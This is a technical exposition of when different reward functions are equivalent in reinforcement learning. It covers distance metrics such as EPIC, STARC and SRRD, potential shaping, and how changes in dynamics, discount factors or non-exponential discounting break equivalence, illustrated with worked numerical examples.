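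STARC did less well in a continuous environment, a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. On a scale from 0 to 2, estimates from samples put the true reward and a shaped copy 0.90 apart, though the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the first distance is too large to show that the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues think the likely cause is that noise can only increase the estimated distance.

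### Later comparisons

Sampling causes a different problem for EPIC, whose formula needs rewards for transitions from every state to every other. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, applied random shaping to a constant reward on eight states and computed the canonical value of one transition 1,000 times. The value was always the same when every transition was available, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

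Their alternative, SRRD, adds terms to the formula so that it relies mostly on transitions that tend to occur in the data. They tested it by using it to find the most similar rewards with known sources, and from those identifying which agent a reward came from. Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Many of the gains were only a few percentage points, but on hand-specified rewards in the game StarCraft II, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.5%. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison because, they argued, calculating values can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, and these distances are meant to avoid that computation.

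EPIC is still in use in 2026. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to show that fine-tuning brings the rewards from vision-language models closer to the true ones. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a simpler calculation for rewards that depend only on the state. For these rewards, EPIC's canonical form reduces to γR(s′) minus a constant, so the EPIC distance can be computed from the correlation between the raw rewards.

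*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies language models that write reward functions for simulated robots and revise them after each round of training. It found almost no relation between the EPIC distance of these rewards from the benchmark's own reward and the trained policy's score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on ten manipulation tasks and +0.08 on four locomotion and reaching tasks. On the manipulation tasks, the rewards from four such methods had distances of about 0.2 to 0.3, against 0.65 for random rewards. Gleave and colleagues had compared very good rewards with very bad ones, and EPIC may be too coarse to rank rewards that are all moderately close. The 2026 distances also cover only transitions made by a competent policy, and the mirage went undetected with that kind of coverage.

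All these tests need a true reward to compare with. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead compares how a reward and a person rank trajectory distributions. Positive scaling never affects the result, but shaping can unless the distributions start from the same states. In the example, collecting from B returns 2 and taking from A returns 1. If B has a potential of 2 and A has 0, shaping changes these returns to 0 and 1, which reverses their order.

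### Finding a readable version of a learned reward

When there is no true reward to compare against, another option is to inspect the learned reward and judge whether it makes sense. Shaping can make this very hard, as the numbers from the bad potential show. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore search the reward's equivalence class for the member that is easiest to read. They allow only potential shaping, which preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, and adjust the potential by gradient descent to minimise an objective. One objective is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Another is the average change between consecutive rewards, which favours smooth ones. Since neither captures everything that makes a reward readable, Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several versions.

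Jenner and Gleave shaped the reward on a 10 × 10 grid, originally 1 at the goal, with three different potentials, one of them random. The search recovered something close to the original each time. It was less successful with rewards learned on the grid from demonstrations or preferences, and these remained noisy. In a task where a car must climb a hill, it made learned rewards much simpler but again left some noise. Jenner and Gleave argue that this noise is probably real error in the learned reward, since the same method removed most or all of the shaping when they applied it to the true reward.

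The simplest reward by these measures may not be the one the designer wrote. In the example, the absolute values of the rewards on the five possible transitions add up to 3 originally and 19.4 after the bad shaping. The smallest total any potential can produce is 2.1, with rewards of 0 for taking, 0 for waiting and reaching B, −1 for waiting and ending the episode, 0.89 for collecting and −0.21 for returning. This version has a smaller total than the original but three non-zero rewards instead of two, and most people would probably find the original easier to understand.

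## What happens to equivalent rewards when the environment's dynamics change?

Redistributing reward over successor states preserves the average reward under a given set of transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the average may change too, so a redistribution that leaves optimal policies unchanged in one environment may alter them in another.

Take the earlier redistribution that adds 1 when waiting leads to B and subtracts 4 when it ends the episode. With or without it, waiting is worth 1.44 when the probability of reaching B is 0.8. Now suppose this probability falls to 0.7. Under the original reward, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.26, still more than the 1 from taking. Under the redistributed reward, the average reward for waiting is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Waiting is then worth only 0.76, and the agent should take. The two rewards gave every policy the same expected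 return at 0.8, but at any probability between about 0.556 and 0.735 they have different optimal policies. (Below 0.556, the agent should take under both.)

### Any average is possible where the dynamics differ

Moving more reward makes the problem worse. The four reward functions below differ only in the reward for waiting, which averages 0 at 0.8 in each case.

| Waiting and reaching B | Waiting and ending | Best policy at 0.8 | Best policy at 0.79 | Best policy at 0.7 |
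|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | wait, collect | wait, collect | wait, collect |
| 1 | −4 | wait, collect | wait, collect | take, collect |
| 20 | −80 | wait, collect | take, collect | take, collect |
| −20 | 80 | wait, collect | wait, return | wait, return |

In the last row, a change of one percentage point makes the agent go round the loop, which has a return of 0 under the original reward.

Suppose someone learns a reward under the transition function τ₁ and uses it under τ₂, and assign any target number to each state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution under τ₁ can turn any reward into one whose average under τ₂ equals the target for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

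The proof solves two equations for each such state and action. For waiting, let u be the reward for reaching B and v the reward for ending:

0.8u + 0.2v = 0

0.7u + 0.3v = target

The solution is u = −2 × target and v = 8 × target. The same method works for any two different distributions over next states. Neither can be a multiple of the other, because both sum to 1, so the two equations always have a solution.

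Small differences in the dynamics require large rewards. If the probability of reaching B falls only to 0.799, lowering the average reward for waiting by 1 takes a reward of 200 for reaching B and −800 for ending. Weighted by the new probabilities, these nearly cancel, leaving an average of −1. Transitions that are impossible under τ₁ need no compensation, so if taking sometimes led to B in the new environment, the reward for that outcome could be anything.

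Actions with unchanged dynamics keep their average rewards, which can limit the policies that redistribution makes optimal. In the example, only the dynamics of waiting change, so no redistribution can make it optimal to take in A and return from B. Taking gives 1, so returning would be worth 0.9, less than the 2 from collecting.

### The worst-case distance

Skalse and Abate express the result as a STARC distance, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. They define the diameter of a set of rewards as the largest distance (strictly, the supremum) between any two of its members. Suppose a type of data, such as an optimal policy or a softmax agent's policy, doesn't change when the reward is redistributed under τ₁. If τ₂ differs from τ₁ at all, the set of rewards that fit any given observation has a diameter of 1 under τ₂.

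To see why, suppose an addition averages to zero under τ₁ but favours some policies under τ₂. Adding a large multiple of it to the true reward gives one new reward, and subtracting the same multiple gives another. Under τ₂ the true reward hardly affects how either one ranks policies, so their rankings are nearly opposite. In the example at 0.7, the rewards in the last two rows of the table are already 0.998 apart if the distance uses advantages under the policy of waiting and collecting.

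This result describes the worst case. The distance between two particular rewards changes gradually with the dynamics. At 0.7, for example, the original reward and the one with 1 and −4 are only about 0.23 apart. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might do better if the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards. Such a learner would have little reason to choose a reward of −800.

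When the dynamics change a lot, equivalent rewards can come to favor opposite behavior even if their values are small. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right lands directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. A second gives −1 for a step directly right, 2 for either diagonal step to the right, and the negatives of these for steps to the left. On the slippery grid, both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down. On a grid without slipping, the first reward is highest for going right and the second is highest for going left.

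The same problem arises when an observer is wrong about the dynamics of the environment where the behaviour took place. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny mistake about the transition function rules out any guarantee of a STARC error below 0.5. If the observer could infer either of two rewards that are almost 1 apart, at least one of them must be almost 0.5 or more from the true reward.

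### Restricting the rewards

A cap on the size of rewards helps in some cases but is not enough by itself, because the effect depends on the size of the redistribution relative to the gaps between actions. If no reward in the example can exceed 10 in size, the furthest we can move in this direction is 2.5 for reaching B and −10 for ending. Waiting then stays better than taking until the probability falls below about 0.77. But if we divide the original reward by 1,000, the gap between waiting and taking shrinks from 0.44 to 0.00044, and a redistribution well within the cap can let a very small change in the dynamics reverse it.

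If rewards can't depend on the next state, redistribution is impossible, so a reward worked out from the Q-values in one environment is correct in any other. A reward worked out from behaviour may not be, because behaviour leaves averaged shaping undetermined, which, like redistribution, depends on the dynamics.

For example, take the deliberately bad potential, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −5. If the shaped rewards are averaged using a 0.8 probability of reaching B, taking gives 0, waiting −4.6 and collecting 7. When the probability falls to 0.7, the averaged reward for waiting stays at −4.6, so waiting is worth −4.6 + 0.63 × 7 = −0.19 and taking is optimal. Without averaging, waiting gives −5.5 for reaching B and −1 for ending, so its expected reward changes with the probability, to −4.15 at 0.7. Waiting is then worth 0.26, and it beats taking by exactly as much as it does under the original reward.

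Since a potential can be as large as we like, the distance can approach 1 in this example even with rewards of the form R(s, a). Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards can avoid some of their negative results, but they think their overall conclusions mostly still hold. A restriction also helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

### Families of environments

A family of transition functions can cover several environments without covering all possible ones. For example, a designer might know only that waiting reaches B with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, or an observer might watch the same agent in several environments. The rewards equivalent to R in every member of the family form the intersection of R's equivalence classes in those environments. Adding a member can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. Even for the family of all transition functions, the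 intersection contains every reward that potential shaping and positive scaling can produce from R.

If an addition must be safe for any original reward, but only at 0.8, the designer can choose Φ(A), Φ(B) and an amount to redistribute. If it must also be safe at 0.7, the redistribution has to average zero at both probabilities, so 0.8u + 0.2v and 0.7u + 0.3v must both be 0. This is only possible if u and v are both 0, which leaves only shaping. Requiring safety at a third probability rules out nothing more, because shaping is safe at every probability.

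More transformations qualify if they only have to preserve the optimal policy of one particular reward. Suppose the designer adds x to the original reward for reaching B and subtracts 4x when waiting ends the episode. Waiting and then collecting stays optimal for every probability from 0.7 to 0.8 as long as x is between about −1.92 and 0.52. Checking the two ends of that range of probabilities is enough, because the value of waiting and then collecting changes linearly with the probability.

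A smaller intersection leaves an observer with less ambiguity about the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that share a reward of the form R(s, a), receive a bonus for randomness and act in different environments. They prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the only averaged shaping the environments have in common is adding a constant.

In the example, a potential that gives the same averaged shaping at 0.8 and 0.7 must satisfy 0.72 × Φ(B) = 0.63 × Φ(B), so Φ(B) is 0. Φ(A) can still take any value because returning works the same way in both environments. If returning also ended the episode one time in ten in the second environment, Φ(A) would have to satisfy 0.9 × Φ(A) = 0.81 × Φ(A), so it would also be 0. The observer could then recover all four rewards exactly.

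However, this works badly if the environments are too similar. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.79, the observer has to infer Φ(B) from a difference of 0.009 × Φ(B), so an error of 0.01 in that difference changes the estimate of Φ(B) by more than 1.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to any number of experts and to approximate knowledge of the dynamics. It also proves that identification can fail when there are exogenous variables, which the agent can't influence, such as the weather. If the weather follows the same pattern in every environment, a potential that depends only on the weather gives the same averaged shaping in all of them, so adding more environments of this kind doesn't remove the ambiguity.

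Feedback from a second environment sometimes adds no information about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two environments where every reward that fits all possible feedback from the first also fits all possible feedback from the second, but not the other way round. A reward learned in the first environment works in both, but one learned only in the second may fail in the first. The paper represents rewards as weights on features of the environment, and what a teacher can convey depends on which feature differences the available trajectories can produce.

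Even an observer with access to every environment can't remove all the ambiguity about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls what remains "representational", because rewards with the same optimal policies in every environment are different ways of writing the same incentives. For rewards that depend only on the state, this ambiguity includes positive scaling and adding a constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) removes the scaling ambiguity by adding a known task reward to the agent's unknown one. Two unknown rewards then lead to the same optimal policies in all environments and tasks only if they differ by a constant. Doubling the unknown reward can now change the optimal policies, because it changes that reward's weight relative to the task reward.

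### Which dynamics give the same optimal actions?

Adding an environment leaves every intersection unchanged if, for every reward, its transition function gives the same optimal actions as that of an existing environment. Batra derives the conditions for this, which depend on the form of the rewards.

For rewards of the form R(s, a), write τ₁(s, a) and τ₂(s, a) for the rows of next-state probabilities. The two transition functions give the same optimal actions for every reward exactly when some invertible matrix L, whose rows each sum to 1, satisfies

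τ₂(s, a) = (τ₁(s, a) + (1/γ) × row s of (L − I)) L⁻¹

for every state and action. The proof uses rewards that make all actions tie. Under τ₁, these are the averaged shaping terms γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). The actions must also tie under τ₂, so every averaged shaping term under τ₁ is also one under τ₂, possibly with a different potential. L converts one potential into the other, and it also converts every policy's values under τ₁ into its values under τ₂. The advantages stay the same for every policy and reward.

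Here is a pair with two states, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.8. L has rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8).

| State | Action | Probability of moving to X under τ₁ | Probability of moving to X under τ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| X | b | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Y | a | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Y | b | 0.175 | 0.25 |

Choosing a instead of b raises the probability of moving to X by 0.45 under τ₁ and by 0.5 under τ₂. But for any policy and reward, the difference in value between X and Y is 10% smaller under τ₂. The two effects cancel, so the agent's choice never depends on which transition function is correct.

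Pairs of equivalent transition functions are common. If there are n states with m actions each, a transition function has mn(n − 1) free parameters. Near any transition function with no zero probabilities, the functions equivalent to it form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions.

When rewards depend only on the state, even larger differences in transition probabilities can leave the optimal policy unchanged. In another of Batra's two-state examples, one action is always more likely than the other to lead to a particular state, so the best action depends only on which state has the higher reward.

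If rewards can depend on the next state, almost all of this ambiguity disappears. Suppose τ₁ and τ₂ differ for some action in a state with at least two actions. Then we can choose a reward for that action that averages 0 under τ₁ and 1 under τ₂. With all other rewards at 0, all actions tie under τ₁ but not under τ₂. For the pair in the table, let action b in state X give a reward of 0.7 for staying in X and −0.3 for moving to Y. Its average reward is 0 under τ₁ and −0.05 under τ₂, so b is worse than a under τ₂. The same kind of redistribution makes a learned reward unreliable in a new environment, but here we can use it to tell which environment the agent is in.

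A difference can remain hidden in a state with only one action, but only if rewarding visits to that state never affects which actions are optimal in any state. Batra's results assume that we know the optimal actions for every reward of the given form. It is still an open question how much we could learn from a finite set of rewards.

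## What happens to equivalent rewards when the discount factor changes?

Redistribution over successor states depends on the transition probabilities but not on the discount factor γ, so it still leaves optimal policies unchanged if γ changes. Potential shaping works under any dynamics, but its formula contains γ, so shaping that is harmless at one discount factor can change the optimal policy at another.

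### One reward at many discount factors

In the example, waiting is worth 1.6γ and beats taking only when γ is above 0.625. Collecting is always best in B, so 0.625 is the only switching point (a discount factor at which the optimal policies change).

Other problems have several. Suppose an agent chooses between two sequences of rewards, one with 0.4, 0 and 1, the other with 0, 1.3 and 0. The first is worth 0.4 + γ² and the second is worth 1.3γ. The difference is

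0.4 − 1.3γ + γ² = (γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8)

The first sequence is therefore better when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, and the second is better in between.

Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) prove in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* that the number of switching points is always finite. The values of a fixed policy solve linear equations that contain γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values. This difference is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. It is also continuous, so the ranking of two policies can't reverse without a tie, and the optimal policies stay the same between neighbouring switching points.

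*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an upper limit on the number of switches for rewards that depend only on the state. It cites a 1968 result by Lippman that two policies can swap places at most 2|S| + 1 times from a given starting state. The version of the example with the extra states T and C has five states, so each pair of policies can swap at most 11 times. There are three ways to behave from A and three from B, which makes three pairs for each state and six in all. The limit is therefore 66 switches, though the example has only one.

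Since there are finitely many switching points, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. In the example, this policy is to wait and collect. How close γ must be depends on the reward. If taking gave 1.59 instead of 1, waiting would be better only when γ was above about 0.994.

If two rewards have the same optimal policies at some discount factor γ, and neither has a switching point there, they also have the same optimal policies at all discount factors close enough to γ. But no single range around γ works for a whole equivalence class, because the class contains rewards with switching points as close to γ as we like.

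### What shaping leaves behind

Suppose a designer shapes a reward using γ₁, but the agent discounts with γ₂. We can split the shaping term into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping for γ₂, so it doesn't affect the optimal policies. The rest is an unintended bonus of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for entering s′, or a penalty if it is negative.

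For example, take the reward shaped at 0.9 with the deliberately bad potential, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −5. It gives 0 for taking, −5.5 for waiting and reaching B, −1 for waiting and ending the episode, and 7 for collecting. If the agent uses a discount factor of 0.8, waiting is worth

0.8 × (−5.5 + 0.8 × 7) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.12

Taking is worth 0, so the agent should take. Under the original reward, waiting is still better at a discount factor of 0.8, since it is worth 1.28 and taking is worth 1. The difference comes from the residue, which imposes a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for entering B. Waiting leads to B with probability 0.8, so it loses 0.4 on average, which turns its lead of 0.28 into a deficit of 0.12.

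Shaping moves the switching point from 0.625 to about 0.821, and a more extreme potential moves it closer to 0.9. For example, if Φ(B) is below −53, the agent takes even at a discount factor of 0.89.

Positive potentials cause a different problem. Suppose A and B both have a potential of 10, and the designer again shapes for a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8, each move between A and B earns an unintended bonus of 1, and the best policy is to go round the loop. At discount factors above 0.9, the bonus becomes a penalty.

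### Additions that are safe at two discount factors

If an addition has to be safe under all dynamics at both γ₁ and γ₂, it must be a shaping term for each of them, though the two potentials may differ:

γ₁Φ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s) = γ₂Φ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s)

Moving the terms in s′ to the left and those in s to the right gives

γ₁Φ₁(s′) − γ₂Φ₂(s′) = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s)

This must hold for every pair of states. The left side doesn't depend on s and the right side doesn't depend on s′, so both must equal some constant k. Then Φ₂ = Φ₁ − k in every state, and substituting this into the left side gives

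Φ₁ = k(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

The potential is therefore the same in every state, so the addition is a constant. In a process that never ends, adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged at every discount factor, so requiring this at a third discount factor rules out no further additions. In a task that ends, the end state must have a potential of 0, so the potential is 0 everywhere and the addition must be zero.

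If the designer knows the dynamics, more additions can survive a change in the discount factor. Redistribution always does, and in the example it is the only addition that does. Taking and collecting lead straight to the end state, so shaping adds −Φ(A) to one and −Φ(B) to the other, whatever the discount factor. An addition that works at two discount factors must therefore have the same Φ(A) and the same Φ(B) at both. But averaged shaping also adds 0.8γΦ(B) − Φ(A) to waiting and γΦ(A) − Φ(B) to returning, and these amounts change with γ unless Φ(A) and Φ(B) are both 0. The designer can freely choose Φ(A), Φ(B) and the amount of redistribution for one discount factor, but only the amount of redistribution if the addition must work for two.

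More reward changes preserve the optimal policies across discount factors if the agent can't control everything in its environment. For example, if day and night alternate whatever the agent does, the designer can add any constant to every daytime reward. In general, an added reward preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and every discount factor if and only if, from each state, its expected value at each future step is the same for all policies. This follows because a policy's expected return is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at each step, and two power series agree for every γ only if all their coefficients match.

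A reward transformation can preserve the optimal policy at two discount factors but change it at one between them. Suppose the designer adds the two sequences from earlier to the rewards for two routes, with 0.4, 0, 1 going to the first and 0, 1.3, 0 to the second. Both routes gain the same amount when γ is 0.5 or 0.8. But at 0.6 the second gains 0.02 more, which changes the optimal policy if the first route was better by less than that.

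### Using an inferred reward at another discount factor

Changing the discount factor also affects observers who infer a reward from behaviour. Suppose shaping with γ₁ never changes a certain type of data, such as an optimal policy or a softmax agent's policy. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ₂ differs from γ₁, some rewards that produce the same data have different optimal policies at γ₂. They also prove that the set of rewards that fit any given observation has a diameter of 1, the largest possible value, under a STARC distance calculated at γ₂.

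Both theorems require that, in at least one state, the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next state. Otherwise, the agent never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor can't affect which policies are optimal.

The proof starts from the equivalent condition that the agent can influence how often it visits some state s. Give s a potential of X and every other state a potential of 0, then add the shaping term for γ₁ to a reward that is zero everywhere. At γ₂, the expected return of a policy π is

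J(π) = (γ₁ − γ₂)X × n(π) − pX

where n(π) is the discounted expected number of times that π enters s, and p is the probability of starting there. All policies tie at γ₁, but at γ₂ the reward ranks them by how often they enter s. In the example, let s be B and X be 1. When a designer shapes at 0.9 and the agent discounts at 0.8, going round the loop has a return of about 0.16, waiting and then collecting has 0.08, and taking has 0.

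Adding and subtracting a large multiple of this term gives two rewards with nearly opposite rankings at γ₂, as with a change of dynamics. If B has a potential of 100 in one shaped reward and −100 in another, the two rewards are equivalent at a discount factor of 0.9 but about 0.996 apart at 0.8. This is a worst case; the original reward and the one shaped with the bad potential are only about 0.19 apart at 0.8.

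A mistake about the agent's discount factor causes a similar failure. Suppose a softmax agent with β = 1 discounts at 0.8, but the observer believes it discounts at 0.9. Even if the observer knows that waiting and returning give 0, they will infer rewards of about 1.72 for taking and 2.77 for collecting, instead of 1 and 2. The inferred reward's switching point is about 0.77, so it wrongly makes taking optimal at a discount factor of 0.7. Skalse and Abate prove that when the observer is wrong about the agent's discount factor, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to give the right optimal policies, whatever discount factor is used with it later.

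Restricting the possible rewards can help. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are non-zero for only one transition. No two of these differ by potential shaping, so the theorems don't apply. However, the weaker restriction to rewards of the form R(s, a) doesn't solve the problem, because averaged shaping still depends on γ.

### Changing the reward to offset a new discount factor

In one known environment, a designer can compensate for a new discount factor by changing the reward. Let V⋆ be the optimal values of R at γ₁, and define

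R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + (γ₁ − γ₂)V⋆(s′)

An agent that uses γ₂ gives less weight to the value of the next state, and the added term makes up the difference:

R′(s, a, s′) + γ₂V⋆(s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ₁V⋆(s′)

The expected value of the right-hand side is the original Q-value, whose maximum over actions is V⋆(s). So V⋆ solves the Bellman optimality equation for R′ at γ₂. Since that equation has only one solution, R′ has the same optimal values, Q-values and policies at γ₂ as R has at γ₁.

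In the example, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The original values are V⋆(A) = 1.44 and V⋆(B) = 2.

| Action | Original reward | Original Q⋆ at 0.6 | New reward | New Q⋆ at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wait | 0 | 0.96 | 0.6 for reaching B, 0 for ending | 1.44 |
| collect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| return | 0 | 0.6 | 0.432 | 1.296 |

At a discount factor of 0.6, the original reward makes taking optimal. With the new reward, all the Q-values are the same as they were at 0.9, including 1.44 for waiting.

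Turner and colleagues prove a version for rewards that depend only on the state. The term added to the reward can't depend on the action, so they use the highest expected next-state value over all actions. The optimal policies and values stay the same, but every gap between action values is multiplied by γ₂/γ₁. They use this result to show that if a way of behaving is the only optimal one for some reward at one discount factor, it is also the only optimal one for some reward at any other.

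Optimal behaviour in a single environment therefore gives no information about the agent's discount factor, since some reward explains the same behaviour at any γ between 0 and 1. But the method doesn't preserve the ranking of all policies. An agent that always waits in A and returns from B with probability 5/9 originally has the same return as one that takes at once. With the new reward and γ = 0.6, its return is about 1.22, while taking at once still gives 1. The term added to the reward also depends on V⋆, and therefore on the original reward and the dynamics.

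The added term is the residue from shaping at γ₁ with V⋆ as the potential, so a reward already shaped this way needs no correction for a new discount factor. The averages of the shaped reward are the optimal advantages. In the example, an agent that waits and collects gets 0 on average at every step, and any departure gets a negative average reward. Waiting and collecting is therefore optimal at every discount factor. So the equivalence class at 0.9 contains both this reward and others that no longer make that policy optimal at 0.89.

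### Agents that don't discount exponentially

So far, rewards have been discounted exponentially, meaning that each further step of delay multiplies them by the same γ. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead allow a reward t steps away to have any weight d(t) between 0 and 1, with d(0) = 1. They are especially interested in hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), because behavioural research suggests that it describes people better than exponential discounting does.

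An agent that discounts this way can change its mind as time passes. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. If they buy it, they can either exercise for −16 and then enjoy the benefits for 30, or go home for 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

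"Optimal" could now mean three different things:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change it. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices. It knows that it won't exercise, so it goes home without buying.

With exponential discounting, all three give the usual optimal policies. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, credit Strotz with proving in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind based solely on the length of the delay that avoids changes of plan. In one of their examples, an agent that counts only the rewards of the next two steps can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step for 2/3, and the reward keeps growing the longer it waits. At each step the agent plans to take the reward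 at the next one, so it never receives any reward.

An agent that discounts exponentially can also change its plans if its discount factor γ changes over time. Gan and colleagues describe a choice between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 at the start prefers to wait for the 110. If its discount factor has fallen to 0.75 one step later, it prefers the 100.

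Ordinary potential shaping no longer works for general discounting. With weights d(t), the shaping terms along a trajectory sum to

−Φ(s₀) + [γd(0) − d(1)]Φ(s₁) + [γd(1) − d(2)]Φ(s₂) + …

The brackets are all zero only if each weight is γ times the one before, which is exponential discounting. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, setting γ = 0.5 makes the first bracket zero, but the second is then 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12.

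Skalse and Abate therefore define shaping by its effect. Two rewards differ by naïve potential shaping if switching from one to the other changes the naïve agent's Q-values for all actions in each state s by the same amount Φ(s). They define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way for the sophisticated agent. If every policy ends the episode within a fixed number of steps, a suitable reward exists for any potential, and we can find it by working backwards from the end. That reward depends on the dynamics and has no simple formula.

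In the gym example, suppose we lower the reward for enjoying the benefits by 28, from 30 to 2. To keep the value of exercising at −1, we raise its reward by 14, from −16 to −2. With exponential discounting at 0.5, these two changes would be enough. But at the start, a naïve agent now values exercising and its benefits at −2/2 + 2/3, which is negative, so it no longer plans to exercise. To keep the value of buying at 1, we must also raise its reward from −1 to 1. A sophisticated agent never expected to exercise, so its reward for buying stays at −1.

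Skalse and Abate prove that a naïve softmax agent's choice probabilities determine its reward up to naïve potential shaping, and that a sophisticated softmax agent's choice probabilities determine its reward up to sophisticated potential shaping. They leave the resolute case open because a resolute agent's choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

A naïve softmax agent thus behaves the same way under the original and altered gym rewards, but someone who discounts exponentially should act differently under each. At γ = 0.9, exercising after buying is worth −16 + 27 = 11 under the original rewards and −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 under the altered ones. An observer who sees someone keep buying memberships and going home therefore can't tell whether a more patient person with the same rewards should exercise.

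Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for all three kinds of softmax agent in any environment that must end, provided that the agent's choices can affect which state it reaches before the end and d(1) differs from the new γ. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, d(1) is 0.5, so the result covers every γ except 0.5. Even at 0.5, the problem arises in some environments, because the weights differ from the second step onwards.

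## Do equivalent rewards teach a learning agent equally well?

Two rewards with the same optimal policies lead to the same behaviour only if the agent finds an optimal policy. A learning agent may fail to find one because it explores too little, stops training too early, or relies on an approximation, such as a small neural network, that can't represent the right values. Its behaviour can then depend on which of the equivalent rewards it learned from.

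### The grid experiments of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested potential shaping on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. As Klassen describes the set-up, each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, which suggests a rough estimate of the optimal value:

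Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

Distance here counts horizontal and vertical steps. The experiments compared agents with no shaping, with Φ₀ as the potential, and with half of Φ₀. Away from the edges of the grid, the average immediate rewards are:

| Potential | Trying to move towards the goal | Trying to move away |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, an agent can't tell from a single step which direction is better. With Φ₀, the immediate rewards differ by 2, roughly the true difference in long-run value. The learning curves show that agents learned fastest with Φ₀, more slowly with half of Φ₀, and slowest without shaping.

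In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. This treats the task as five equal stages and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. Each flag earns a bonus of t/5, and moves between flags earn nothing extra. Even this crude potential sped up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate worked better still.

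The ideal potential would be V⋆, which leaves the agent only one-step choices to learn.

### Delay and noise

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) uses the "reward horizon" to explain why shaping helps. The horizon is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. The paper describes a simple algorithm whose learning time can grow exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. The algorithm only has to learn about states that a good policy is likely to visit.

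They also varied the delay directly, in a simulation of a two-legged walker that takes about 30 actions per episode. Agents received the same shaping signal after every action, or its average after every 5 or every 15 actions. The table shows when the average distance walked over ten runs first reached 11 metres.

| Shaping signal | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
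| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

(This signal need not be potential-based, so the experiment is evidence about speed and not about which policy is optimal.)

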